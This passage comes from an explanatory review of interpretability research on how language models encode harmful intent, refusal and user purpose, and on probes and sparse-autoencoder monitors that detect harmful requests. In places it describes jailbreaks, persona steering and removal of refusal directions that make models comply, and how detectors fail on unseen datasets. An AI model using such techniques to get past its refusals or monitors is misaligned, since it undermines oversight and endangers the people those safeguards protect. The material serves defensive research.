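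The result for the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues interpret the unchanged "No" for harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgement stayed the same. But "No" is also a word of refusal, so adding the direction could produce it regardless of the model's judgement. The bomb example suggests this, because adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which in this task means that making a bomb is harmless. Repeating the test with the two answers swapped, or with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", would help distinguish these explanations.

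When Reblitz-Richardson ran the task on newer models, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, he gave the harm direction the same length as a random one, and it flipped no replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence from his study therefore comes from the Qwen model.

He also tested the separation by removing the refusal direction and measuring how well the models judged whether actions were right or wrong. On OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on the moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Refusal and moral judgement thus seem more entangled in some models than in others.

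### Latent Guard

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, a monitor might do better to read that representation than to wait for a refusal. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which takes the model's activation at the end of the instruction and classifies the request by the nearest cluster. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. When the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged.

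These properties are useful in a monitor, particularly the last, because removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove the signal. But the test cases were grouped by attack method and by the model's response, not by topic. A detector that had learned which subjects are dangerous could also keep working despite persuasion and retraining, because neither changes what the request is about.

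### Harm directions that differ by category

Zhao and colleagues also compared directions across categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied by category, while the refusal directions were more consistent. This matters more for the question of purpose and topic than the separation of harm from refusal does, because it suggests that the model's encoding at the end of the instruction partly represents the kind of harm, which largely follows subject matter.

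The refusal directions are likely similar across subjects because a model declines to help with fraud in much the same words as it declines to help with weapons. There are at least two possible reasons why the harmfulness directions vary. The model might compute harm separately for each subject, or it might have one general harm signal that the method of building the directions mixes with information about the subject.

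Suppose the activation for a harmful request in category k is the sum of a general harm component c and a subject component tₖ, and that harmless requests on assorted everyday subjects average out to zero. The direction for category k is then

vₖ = c + tₖ

If the subject components are perpendicular to c and to one another, with c of length 1 and each tₖ of length 2, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories is

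1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2

The two directions are about 78° apart, even though the model in this example represents harm identically in both categories. If the researcher instead subtracted harmless requests on the same subject, tₖ would cancel and every category would give the direction c. Any differences that remained after matching subjects this way would be evidence that the model encodes harm itself differently for different subjects.

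The same mixture could affect the reply-inversion task. If researchers add a vector that contains both harm and the subject of explosives to a request about cake, the model might answer "Certainly" because the request now resembles one about explosives. The model is asked only whether the request could cause harm, so its answer would not show that the subject had changed too.

Other evidence points to a strong common component. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, the study of 55 kinds of harm described earlier, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions the 55 probe directions occupied in Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single component accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. The training data may explain why this appears to contradict the variation between categories. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten everyday instructions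 taken from Alpaca. If the everyday instructions are similar for every probe, all 55 directions will share whatever distinguishes those instructions from the harmful prompts, including their style. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on familiar data and 65% on unfamiliar collections, so at least some of what they had learned was specific to the data.

Judged harm is therefore probably linked to topic to some extent, but these experiments cannot show how much of that link comes from the model and how much from the choice of harmless requests.

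### How the two directions relate at different depths

The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from a collection of ordinary chats. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. They were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A study that looked only at layer 12 might therefore conclude that harm and refusal are one thing. The same general structure appeared in five model families.

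The angle between directions taken from two different tokens may partly reflect the tokens' positions. To avoid this problem, Chua and colleagues computed another pair of directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. They contrasted harmful replies with benign ones to get the harm direction. For refusal, they contrasted refusals with harmful replies to the same requests, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction. At layer 27, each new direction aligned with its counterpart from the prompt, and the harm and refusal directions were again nearly perpendicular, so position alone does not explain the separation.

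However, the refusal contrast controls for topic better than the harm contrast does. It holds the request fixed, so the request's subject largely cancels out. The harm contrast compares replies to harmful requests with replies to a different set of safe requests, so the resulting direction can still include subject matter.

Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of attack that get models to comply with harmful requests. The first lowered only the refusal signal in the prompt, the second lowered only the harm signal, and the third lowered both. With the first two, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing its reply, and with the third it partially recovered. A harmful request that escapes detection in the prompt may therefore be detectable in the answer. But this would reveal only the content of the answer, and the same technical explanation could go to an investigator or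 an attacker.

The HARC method trains a model to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. It cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Refusal also depends on the model's persona

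Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found another influence on refusal that need not involve a change in judged harm. They prompted models to play a compliant character and its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations as a compliant-persona direction. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, far from the −1 of an exact reversal.

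Adding the persona direction at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Only 42.2% of the steered replies complied, while 56.2% were broken or incoherent. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

To find out where the persona took effect, Zhong and Li tried to restore Llama's refusals. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 had almost no effect, leaving the refusal rate at 2.6%. The rate rose to 42.8% when they added it at layer 22, and to 65.5% when they added it at layers 22 and 24. They infer that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the persona blocks its expression in later layers.

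The researchers regard another test as the strongest evidence. Removing the persona component at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but they had just added it at that layer, so the removal mostly undid the steering. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona component there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Removal at layer 18 was bound to fail because the persona direction was not added until layer 20. The experiment shows that a persona added late can override refusal, but it is weaker evidence that personas normally act in these layers.

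In research on user intent, refusal rates are a poor measure of how a model has interpreted a request. Two prompts can produce the same internal judgement of harm but different replies, because one of them also shifts the model toward a more compliant persona.

### Different reasons for refusing

Refusal directions vary more when researchers include refusals unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests that exceed the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two types was typically 0.4 to 0.6, although the directions for types concerned with safety and content policy were closer to one another. At high strength, steering along any of the directions raised refusals of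 harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. The directions differed mainly in the reason the model gave for refusing.

Several other studies also found that refusal has more than one component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that separate directions for lack of knowledge and for safety led models to give different reasons for refusing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that five dimensions were not enough to capture refusal in general contexts on two models. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), one intervention made Gemma-2-9B refuse to teach Spanish on the grounds that learning a language is "potentially dangerous". The model still described the request as about Spanish, so the intervention changed the reason for refusing but not the topic.

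Joad and colleagues came closer to controlling for topic. They had a language model rewrite the 32 requests used to build a refusal direction, keeping each request's subject but changing the type of refusal it invited. They then rebuilt the direction from the rewritten requests and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When safety requests were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26. For example, when asked about human taxidermy, the steered model replied that an AI cannot perform taxidermy instead of calling the practice illegal.

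The effect varied across the six kinds of rewriting. Two did not produce the intended change, and three others added only four to seven refusals of the intended type. Some of the change might also have come from steering in general, because the comparison was with the unsteered model rather than one steered along the original direction. Still, the method holds the subject of the requests fixed while changing something else, and it could be adapted to study their purpose.

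### Steering purpose while holding the topic fixed

Separating harm from refusal does not solve the malware investigator's problem, because a model's harm signal could be quite distinct from its refusal signal and still respond to malware as a subject, regardless of the user's purpose. Kwon's steering came closer to testing purpose directly, but none of the purposes involved harm. None of these studies steered the purpose of a request and checked whether the answer stayed on the same topic.

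Such an experiment could start with pairs of messages on many subjects. Both messages in a pair would end with the same request, such as to explain what a program does when it runs, and an earlier sentence would indicate whether the sender was cleaning up after a break-in or planning one. For each subject k, let aₖ be the average activation when the sender plans an attack and dₖ the average when the sender is defending against one. With K subjects in the training data, the purpose direction would be

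p = (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − dₖ)

Each subtraction removes the subject's effect on the activations, to the extent that this effect is the same for both purposes. The researcher would compute p from subjects such as fraud and chemistry, add it to the activations for the malware investigator's message, and ask the model in separate runs what the message is about and what the sender wants. The possible explanations predict different results.

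| What the added direction carries | Answer about the subject | Answer about the sender's aim | Ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Malware | To carry out an attack | What an attacker would receive for the same request |
| Subject matter | Fraud or chemicals | Could change with the subject | Drifts towards the new subject |
| Refusal only | Malware | To clean up after a break-in | Refuses |

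People who did not know which replies were steered would judge whether each one was still about malware. A separate topic probe could check the activations for the same thing, in line with Harding's proposal. Steering with random directions of the same length would serve as a control. Subtracting p from the attacker's message should produce the opposite change.

A direction that passed might still represent harmfulness across subjects rather than the user's purpose, because attackers and defenders differ in both. A second set of pairs could address this by contrasting two legitimate purposes, such as investigating a break-in and preparing a lesson for security students. Neither calls for a refusal, so a successful intervention would have to turn an explanation suited to an incident report into an explanation of the same program suited to a class.

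## What sparse autoencoder features capture

A purpose direction built from attackers' and defenders' messages can only reflect a distinction that the researcher chose to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels for intent. If a feature activated on attackers' requests across many subjects but not on defenders' requests about the same subjects, the researcher would have found the distinction in the activations rather than imposing it through labels.

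The dictionaries are large enough to include a feature for the user's purpose, but they may still lack one. A dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at an average token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but failing to find a purpose feature would be weak evidence that a model does not encode purpose.

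### Reading a feature's label

Researchers usually name features after the texts that activate them most strongly, so quite different features can get the same name. The table shows three invented features and which requests from the malware and cooking example would activate each one.

| Feature responds to | Harmful, malware | Legitimate, malware | Harmful, cooking | Legitimate, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
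| Harmful purpose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Malware as a subject | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks using malware | Yes | No | No | No |

If most of the malware texts in a collection are attacks, and most of the attacks involve malware, the strongest examples for all three features could be the same texts. Someone reading them might label each feature "malicious request". Only the rarer requests, those that involve malware but aren't attacks and those that are attacks but don't involve malware, would show how the features differ.

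A feature can also respond to the genre of a text. *When Benchmarks Lie* gives an example from a classifier trained on features of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. The prompt asks the model to play ARIA, an AI from a universe without restrictions on information, and to explain how to synthesise energetic materials. The classifier adds up the features' contributions, each of which is the feature's activation multiplied by a learned weight. A feature labelled as toxic roleplay contributed the most, 15.9. A feature for non-English or encoded text contributed 10.8, although the prompt is in plain English. The feature for chemicals and explosives contributed 3.2, and the feature whose label comes closest to describing a purpose, instructions to ignore safety rules, contributed 2.5.

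The classifier reached the right verdict, but a novelist's harmless roleplay prompt might activate several of the same features.

### Testing on datasets left out of training

Fomin examined how much such classifiers depend on recognising where a prompt came from. He combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary instructions and emails. He merged two of the datasets for testing, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by identifying its dataset.

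Ordinary five-fold cross-validation does not expose this shortcut because it splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. A held-out-dataset test trains on 16 datasets and tests on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. For probes on the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 on unseen datasets. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two small Qwen models.

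Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts when the classifier had not trained on the dataset, so datasets with only one label cannot fully explain the drop.

On Llama, a probe on sparse features had an AUROC of 0.838 on unseen datasets, which was worse than the raw probe. The probes used different layers, but this probably matters little, because a raw probe on the autoencoder's layer was about as accurate as one on the final layer. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified correctly in six of the datasets when it had not trained on them.

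| Dataset left out | Contents | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| BIPIA | Mostly instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 26.1% |
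| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Much of the sparse probe's disadvantage comes from BIPIA, the largest dataset. Its accuracy across all prompts was 74.5%, against 81.8% for the raw probe, but the 7.3-point difference shrinks to about 2 without BIPIA. BIPIA's attacks are injections, so the user may be entirely honest. On AdvBench and WildJailbreak, where the user is asking for harm, the sparse probe did slightly better. The comparison between 0.912 and 0.838 therefore mostly measures detection of hidden instructions and gives little evidence about which method is better at identifying a user's purpose.

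The ranking also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-27B, the sparse probe was more accurate on unseen datasets, at 76.2% against 68.3%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features were tied to particular datasets, Fomin checked how each feature's weight changed when he removed a dataset from the training data. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the datasets included, and wⱼ(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention score is

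rⱼ = minᵢ [ wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ ]

The minimum corresponds to the dataset whose removal reduces the weight most. A score near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A negative score means removing some dataset reverses the feature's effect. The table shows the calculation for two invented features and three datasets.

| Feature | Full weight | Without AdvBench | Without BIPIA | Without Mosscap | Retention |
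|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret passwords | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Explosives | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

For the password feature, the smallest ratio is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so nearly all of its weight depends on Mosscap. The explosives feature never loses more than a fifth of its weight.

*When Benchmarks Lie* counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

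Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so comparing those rates might have identified them. The other six were active considerably more often on malicious prompts and looked like good detectors. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Shortcuts may not explain why the probes do worse on unseen datasets. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried overlapping information. Removing the 22 shortcuts on Gemma improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does "not claim shortcuts cause the gap". Gemma's results also fit poorly with that explanation, since the sparse probe beat the raw one there despite having the larger share of shortcuts.

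Another experiment suggests that information about the dataset and the attack is hard to separate. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from sparse features and 89.1% from raw activations. Fomin then deleted the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Changes on individual datasets ranged from a 21-point gain to a 34-point loss. Some overlap is to be expected, because recognizing that a prompt resembles AdvBench partly means recognizing that it is a direct request for something harmful.

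Retention does not separate purpose from topic either. Only Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it contain attempts to extract a password, so a feature that correctly identified this aim could still score low. The explosives feature scores high because several malicious datasets contain requests about explosives, but it would also respond to a mining engineer's questions about them. A feature that passes the test is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, but it may still track a dangerous subject rather than a harmful purpose.

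### Google DeepMind's test of harmful-intent detection

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful user intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 in a post titled *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*. They had expected a probe limited to a few features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

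The researchers used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The unfamiliar test set combined prompts that only sound toxic, an internal collection of chats, and AdvBench. The researchers also wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, using four in training and two others in the test. A request kept the label "harmful" even if the jailbreak made the model comply.

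Harmless prompts that contain a harmful request are the most relevant part of the design for separating purpose from topic, because the subject and most of the words stay the same while the requested action becomes harmless. In some training prompts, the task was to count the words in the text. In others, the request appeared in a numbered list with an instruction to ignore that item. The unfamiliar set used different instructions, such as to repeat the text in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

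| Probe | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Best single sparse feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 sparse features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The researchers then retrained the autoencoders on chat data, in case the original ones had missed features specific to conversations. This closed only about half of the gap.

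The linear probe's result is striking, given how badly broadly trained probes did on Schwarz's pairs. The AUROC of 0.999 covers the whole test set and is not broken down by type of prompt, but it still limits how badly the probe can have done on the transformed requests. Suppose they made up a tenth of the harmless test prompts. At most one comparison in a thousand went wrong overall, so even if every error involved this tenth, its own AUROC would be at least

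1 − 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.99

The probe was trained on similar prompts and Schwarz's broadly trained probes were not, which probably explains much of the difference. Kale and Vishwanath's injection probes also improved when their training data included harmless counterparts. The test is also easier than Schwarz's because counting the words in a request is plainly not an attempt to carry it out. The data contain no cases like that of a malware investigator, who does want a substantive answer about the malware.

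Part of the sparse probes' disadvantage came from information that the autoencoder had lost. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data, this probe scored less than 0.002 below one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar data it scored 0.048 below. The reconstructions had preserved the information needed for the training prompts better than the information needed for new ones.

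Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have learned features for accidental patterns as readily as features for the real distinction, in which case limiting the probe to a few features would not favour the right ones. The researchers suspect a mixture of these. This experiment and other disappointing results led the team to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

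The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find real concepts. In his view, even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In reply, the DeepMind side conceded that such probes are only one use of autoencoders, but maintained that the size of the gap implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent "isn't a true concept" or because the autoencoders were poor.

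Another commenter in the same discussion described a third possibility. The model might have a concept that correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent but isn't identical to it. A feature for the model's concept would look like a slightly inaccurate detector of the benchmark's concept, while a linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels would adjust to them. This matters for research on user intent because researchers' labels only approximate what users want. A sparse feature could therefore score lower than a linear probe and still be a better guide to how the model sorts requests.

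The features were useful for inspecting the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the final tests, which also helped the linear probe. Such checks may not require an autoencoder, however. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) identified accidental correlations about as well with simpler methods.

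### The topic-model argument

A possible, more theoretical explanation for these results is that sparse autoencoders are built to find topics. Girrbach and Akata (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that the usual training objective follows from a model of how topics combine in a document.

They begin with latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method for finding topics in a collection of texts. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each word as a draw from one of them. They adapt this to embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise whole documents. In their version, an embedding D is the sum of many small contributions, each pointing in the direction of one topic, plus random noise. The contributions from topic k add up to a total strength aₖ, which cannot be negative. If W is the matrix of topic directions and a is the list of strengths, the most probable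 strengths for a given embedding are those that minimise

(1 / 2σ²) ‖D − Wa‖² + β Σₖ aₖ

The first term penalises differences between the embedding and its reconstruction, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second term comes from assuming that large total strengths are improbable. A common type of sparse autoencoder minimises the same expression in training, with features in place of topics. The derivation assumes that each topic has one fixed direction and that the topics' strengths are independent. Girrbach and Akata conclude from the derivation that features are better understood as themes that jointly describe a text than as separate controls for steering a model.

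In tests on documents and images, one study merged sparse autoencoder features into topics and had a language model judge whether each topic's most typical words belonged together. With 50 topics, the language model picked out a word that did not belong 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best competing method.

This supports the view that features capture themes in document embeddings, but the tests did not involve a chat model's activations during a conversation. The derivation also uses "topic" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to mean any component that recurs across texts and adds to the others. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, and that features may capture these too. If purpose added its own recurring component, the same mathematics would allow a feature for it.

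The formula does suggest two reasons why a separate purpose feature might be missing. The penalty β removes weak components altogether. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and σ² is 1, then a component of size c receives the strength

a = max(0, c − β)

In the malware and cooking example, a malware attack was at 3 on the topic axis and 1 on the purpose axis. With β = 1, the topic feature gets a strength of 2 and the purpose feature gets 0. The reconstruction keeps the subject and loses the purpose, even though a linear probe could read the purpose from the original activation. This kind of loss could contribute to the drop that Smith and colleagues found when they probed reconstructions. Some other autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features for each token, which also tends to remove weak components.

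The penalty also favours combined features. Reconstructing the same malware attack exactly with one feature for topic and another for purpose requires a total strength of 3 + 1 = 4. A single feature for malware attacks, in the direction (3, 1), requires only √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. A large enough dictionary may therefore learn separate features for malware attacks, malware investigations, fraud and so on, without any general feature for harmful purpose.

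Features that combine intent with subject matter would explain the pattern in DeepMind's experiment. No single feature could detect all the harmful requests. About 20 together could cover those in the training data, but they would miss some kinds of request in the unfamiliar data. This explanation is speculative because the experiment did not check what the selected features responded to.

### Monitoring topics with sparse features

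Features carry a lot of information about subject matter. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) uses them to track the topic of a response token by token as a model generates it. The method is intended to keep a company's assistant within its role, for example by detecting when a billing assistant drifts into legal advice.

Mallagundla and Patel had a language model write 10,000 short conversations, most of which covered several of seven business topics, including finance, law and healthcare. They ran these through Gemma 3 1B and 4B and took features from the last ten layers of each model. They kept 150 features per layer and trained small networks to predict the topic of each token.

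On the 1B model, the best network using autoencoder features reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged equally over the seven topics) of 97.3%, compared with 96.7% for the best network using raw activations. On the 4B model, raw activations were slightly ahead, at 97.5% to 97.1%. The autoencoder's main benefit was a smaller monitor, which had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters when the set of features was fixed in advance, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for the networks using the 4B model's raw activations.

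One method selected the features with the largest total activation, without using topic labels. On the 1B model, these features gave a macro-F1 of 94.3% to 96.2%, so the most active features were already highly informative about the subject, as expected from the topic-model argument. On the 4B model, the same method gave only 87.4% to 92.4%, and using the labels to select features raised the scores to 94.9% or more.

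The topic signal depended mostly on the content of each passage. Replacing a passage with another on the same topic did not change the scores, and inserting jokes or reordering the passages lowered them by at most 5 points.

Mallagundla and Patel did not test whether the features capture purpose, and some of their topics include a requested action. One passage labelled "Enterprise documents" answers a request to turn some lessons into an internal memo, while one labelled "Customer service" helps with a duplicate charge. A detector could distinguish these passages by task as well as by subject, so high accuracy on these labels does not show that the features represent subject alone.

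### The same request inside a jailbreak

A feature that represents what the user wants should stay active when the user puts the same harmful request inside a jailbreak. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared feature activations on the same words with and without the surrounding jailbreak. They ranked the features by how consistently their activation changed and examined the top 25 on Llama-3.1-8B. All 25 were weaker inside the jailbreak, and only six were active there on any of the training prompts.

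Few of the labels were obviously related to harm. The top feature's label concerned freedom of speech and assembly, and others referred to musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. Assogba and colleagues write that single features remain hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour. The features were more useful as a group, because restoring their lost activity made jailbreaks less effective. However, this often required tens or hundreds of features and made the models worse at following instructions.

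These 25 features do not track the user's purpose, since their activity fell while the request stayed the same. Other features might, because the method selects features that change, so one that kept tracking the harmful request through every jailbreak would never appear on the list. The drop in activity may also have little to do with harm. A jailbreak often places text before the request, and that alone would weaken a feature that responds to the beginning of a prompt. On the plain requests, most of the top features had nearly the same average activation, about 11, despite their unrelated labels, which suggests a common cause.

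None of these studies isolates a feature that varies with purpose while the topic stays fixed. A researcher could look for one by running an existing autoencoder on matched requests and keeping the features that are more active for the same purpose in every pair. Kwon's messages suit this test because their endings are identical, but they have only eight pairs of openings. A feature that responded at random would have a 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128 chance of favouring the same purpose in all eight pairs. If all 131,072 features in the Llama dictionary responded at random, about 1,024 would pass. With Schwarz's 450 pairs, a chance pass is very unlikely, but a feature could still pass by responding to verbs such as "write" and "review".

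## Whether the signal survives rewording and typing errors

If an internal signal represents purpose, it should stay nearly the same when someone rewords a request, and change when the purpose changes but most of the words don't. Both tests are needed because a probe that gave every request the same score would pass the first, and a word counter would pass the second whenever the change of purpose changed a word. A sparse feature that responds to verbs such as "write" and "review" can pass a test on matched requests, but it should fail once people express the same purposes in other words.

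Rewording can also change the evidence of the sender's purpose. The two questions about igniting a pyrotechnic material asked for the same information, but one read like an engineering problem, so a good probe might reasonably score them differently. Typing errors are a cleaner test because a misspelled word rarely reveals anything about what the sender wants.

### Dividing up the variation in a model's answers

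*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) applies the test to models' answers instead of their activations. By its definition, a model understands intent if its answers stay the same when only the wording changes and shift when the goal changes. The paper gives the example of a traveller who asks for the fastest way to Terminal B, or who says their flight is boarding soon and asks for a shortcut there. Both questions should get the same answer, while a question about how crowded the terminal is should get a different one.

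For questions with numerical answers, let v be the answer, g the user's goal and p the exact prompt. The variance of the answers then splits into three shares:

IS = Var(E[v | g]) / Var(v)

AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | g)] / Var(v)

MU = E[Var(v | p)] / Var(v)

IS + AS + MU = 1

Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share of the variation among answers that is due to the goal. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share due to wording when the goal stays fixed. Model uncertainty (MU) is the remainder, the variation among answers to an identical prompt.

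Suppose people ask how many minutes a taxi to the airport will take at 3 a.m. or 8 a.m., and each question has two wordings. For each prompt, the model gives one of two answers, each half the time.

| Time of journey | Answers to wording 1 | Answers to wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 18 or 26 | 24 or 32 |
| 8 a.m. | 28 or 36 | 34 or 42 |

The average answer is 25 minutes for 3 a.m. and 35 for 8 a.m. Each is 5 minutes from the overall average of 30, so the goal contributes a variance of 5² = 25. The wording moves the average by 3 minutes either way, which adds 3² = 9, and repeated answers to one prompt lie 4 minutes from their average, which adds 4² = 16. The total variance is 50, so the goal's share (IS) is 25/50 = 0.50, the wording's share (AS) is 9/50 = 0.18, and the share from repeated answers (MU) is 16/50 = 0.32.

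Kunievsky and Evans tested five Llama and Gemma models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on estimation questions about subjects such as travel, money and health. They produced ten wordings of each question by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English, and used GPT-4.1 to discard versions whose meaning had changed. The goal explained about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and the goal made up a smaller share of the variance explained by goal and wording together than it did in the small models.

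This last comparison can overrate a weak model. In the taxi example, the goal's share of the explained variance is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.18) ≈ 0.74. A model with an IS of 0.20 and an AS of 0.05 would get 0.80, even though its answers hardly depend on the goal. Kunievsky and Evans therefore combine this ratio with IS in a harmonic mean, which is 0.60 for the taxi model and 0.32 for the weaker one. The larger models scored higher on the combined index, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma differed only modestly.

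"Intent" in this study means the answer the user wants, and the researchers varied it by changing a detail such as the income in a question about tax. By this definition, an investigator and an attacker who both want a program explained have the same intent. Researchers could still use the method to test a probe for the user's purpose by replacing v with the probe's score. MU would then be zero, since identical prompts produce identical activations, leaving only the shares for purpose and wording. Researchers would have to calculate these shares separately for each topic, so that differences between topics did not count as differences in purpose.

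### Three ways a probe can fail on reworded text

When a probe stops working after a change of wording, the cause may be its threshold, the features it detects, or the model's own representation.

Suppose a probe flags requests that score above 4. It gives two harmful requests scores of 8 and 6, and two harmless ones scores of 2 and 1. After translation, the harmful requests score 3 and 2.5 and the harmless ones 0 and −1. The probe now misses both harmful requests, but it still ranks them above the harmless ones, and lowering the threshold to 1 would separate the two groups again.

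In other cases the ranking itself gets worse. The model may still encode purpose in a way that holds for both wordings, but at a token or along a direction the probe does not use. Or the representation may have changed, so that no single probe works for both.

| What has failed | Ranking by the old probe | What would restore performance |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Still good | A new threshold |
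| The choice of what to read | Worse | One new probe that works for both wordings |
| The representation | Worse | A separate probe for each wording, or nothing if the information is gone |

A fall in AUROC is therefore not enough to show that the representation has moved. Someone has to look for a better probe first.

### Ordinary typing errors

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how typing errors affect a linear probe for malicious intent in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, scams and prompt injections. The probe reads the final layer's activation at the last token of the user's message.

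The researchers then added the kinds of errors people make when typing in a hurry. Where the text allowed, they hit a neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one, misplaced a capital letter, and changed the final punctuation. They made about three edits per message.

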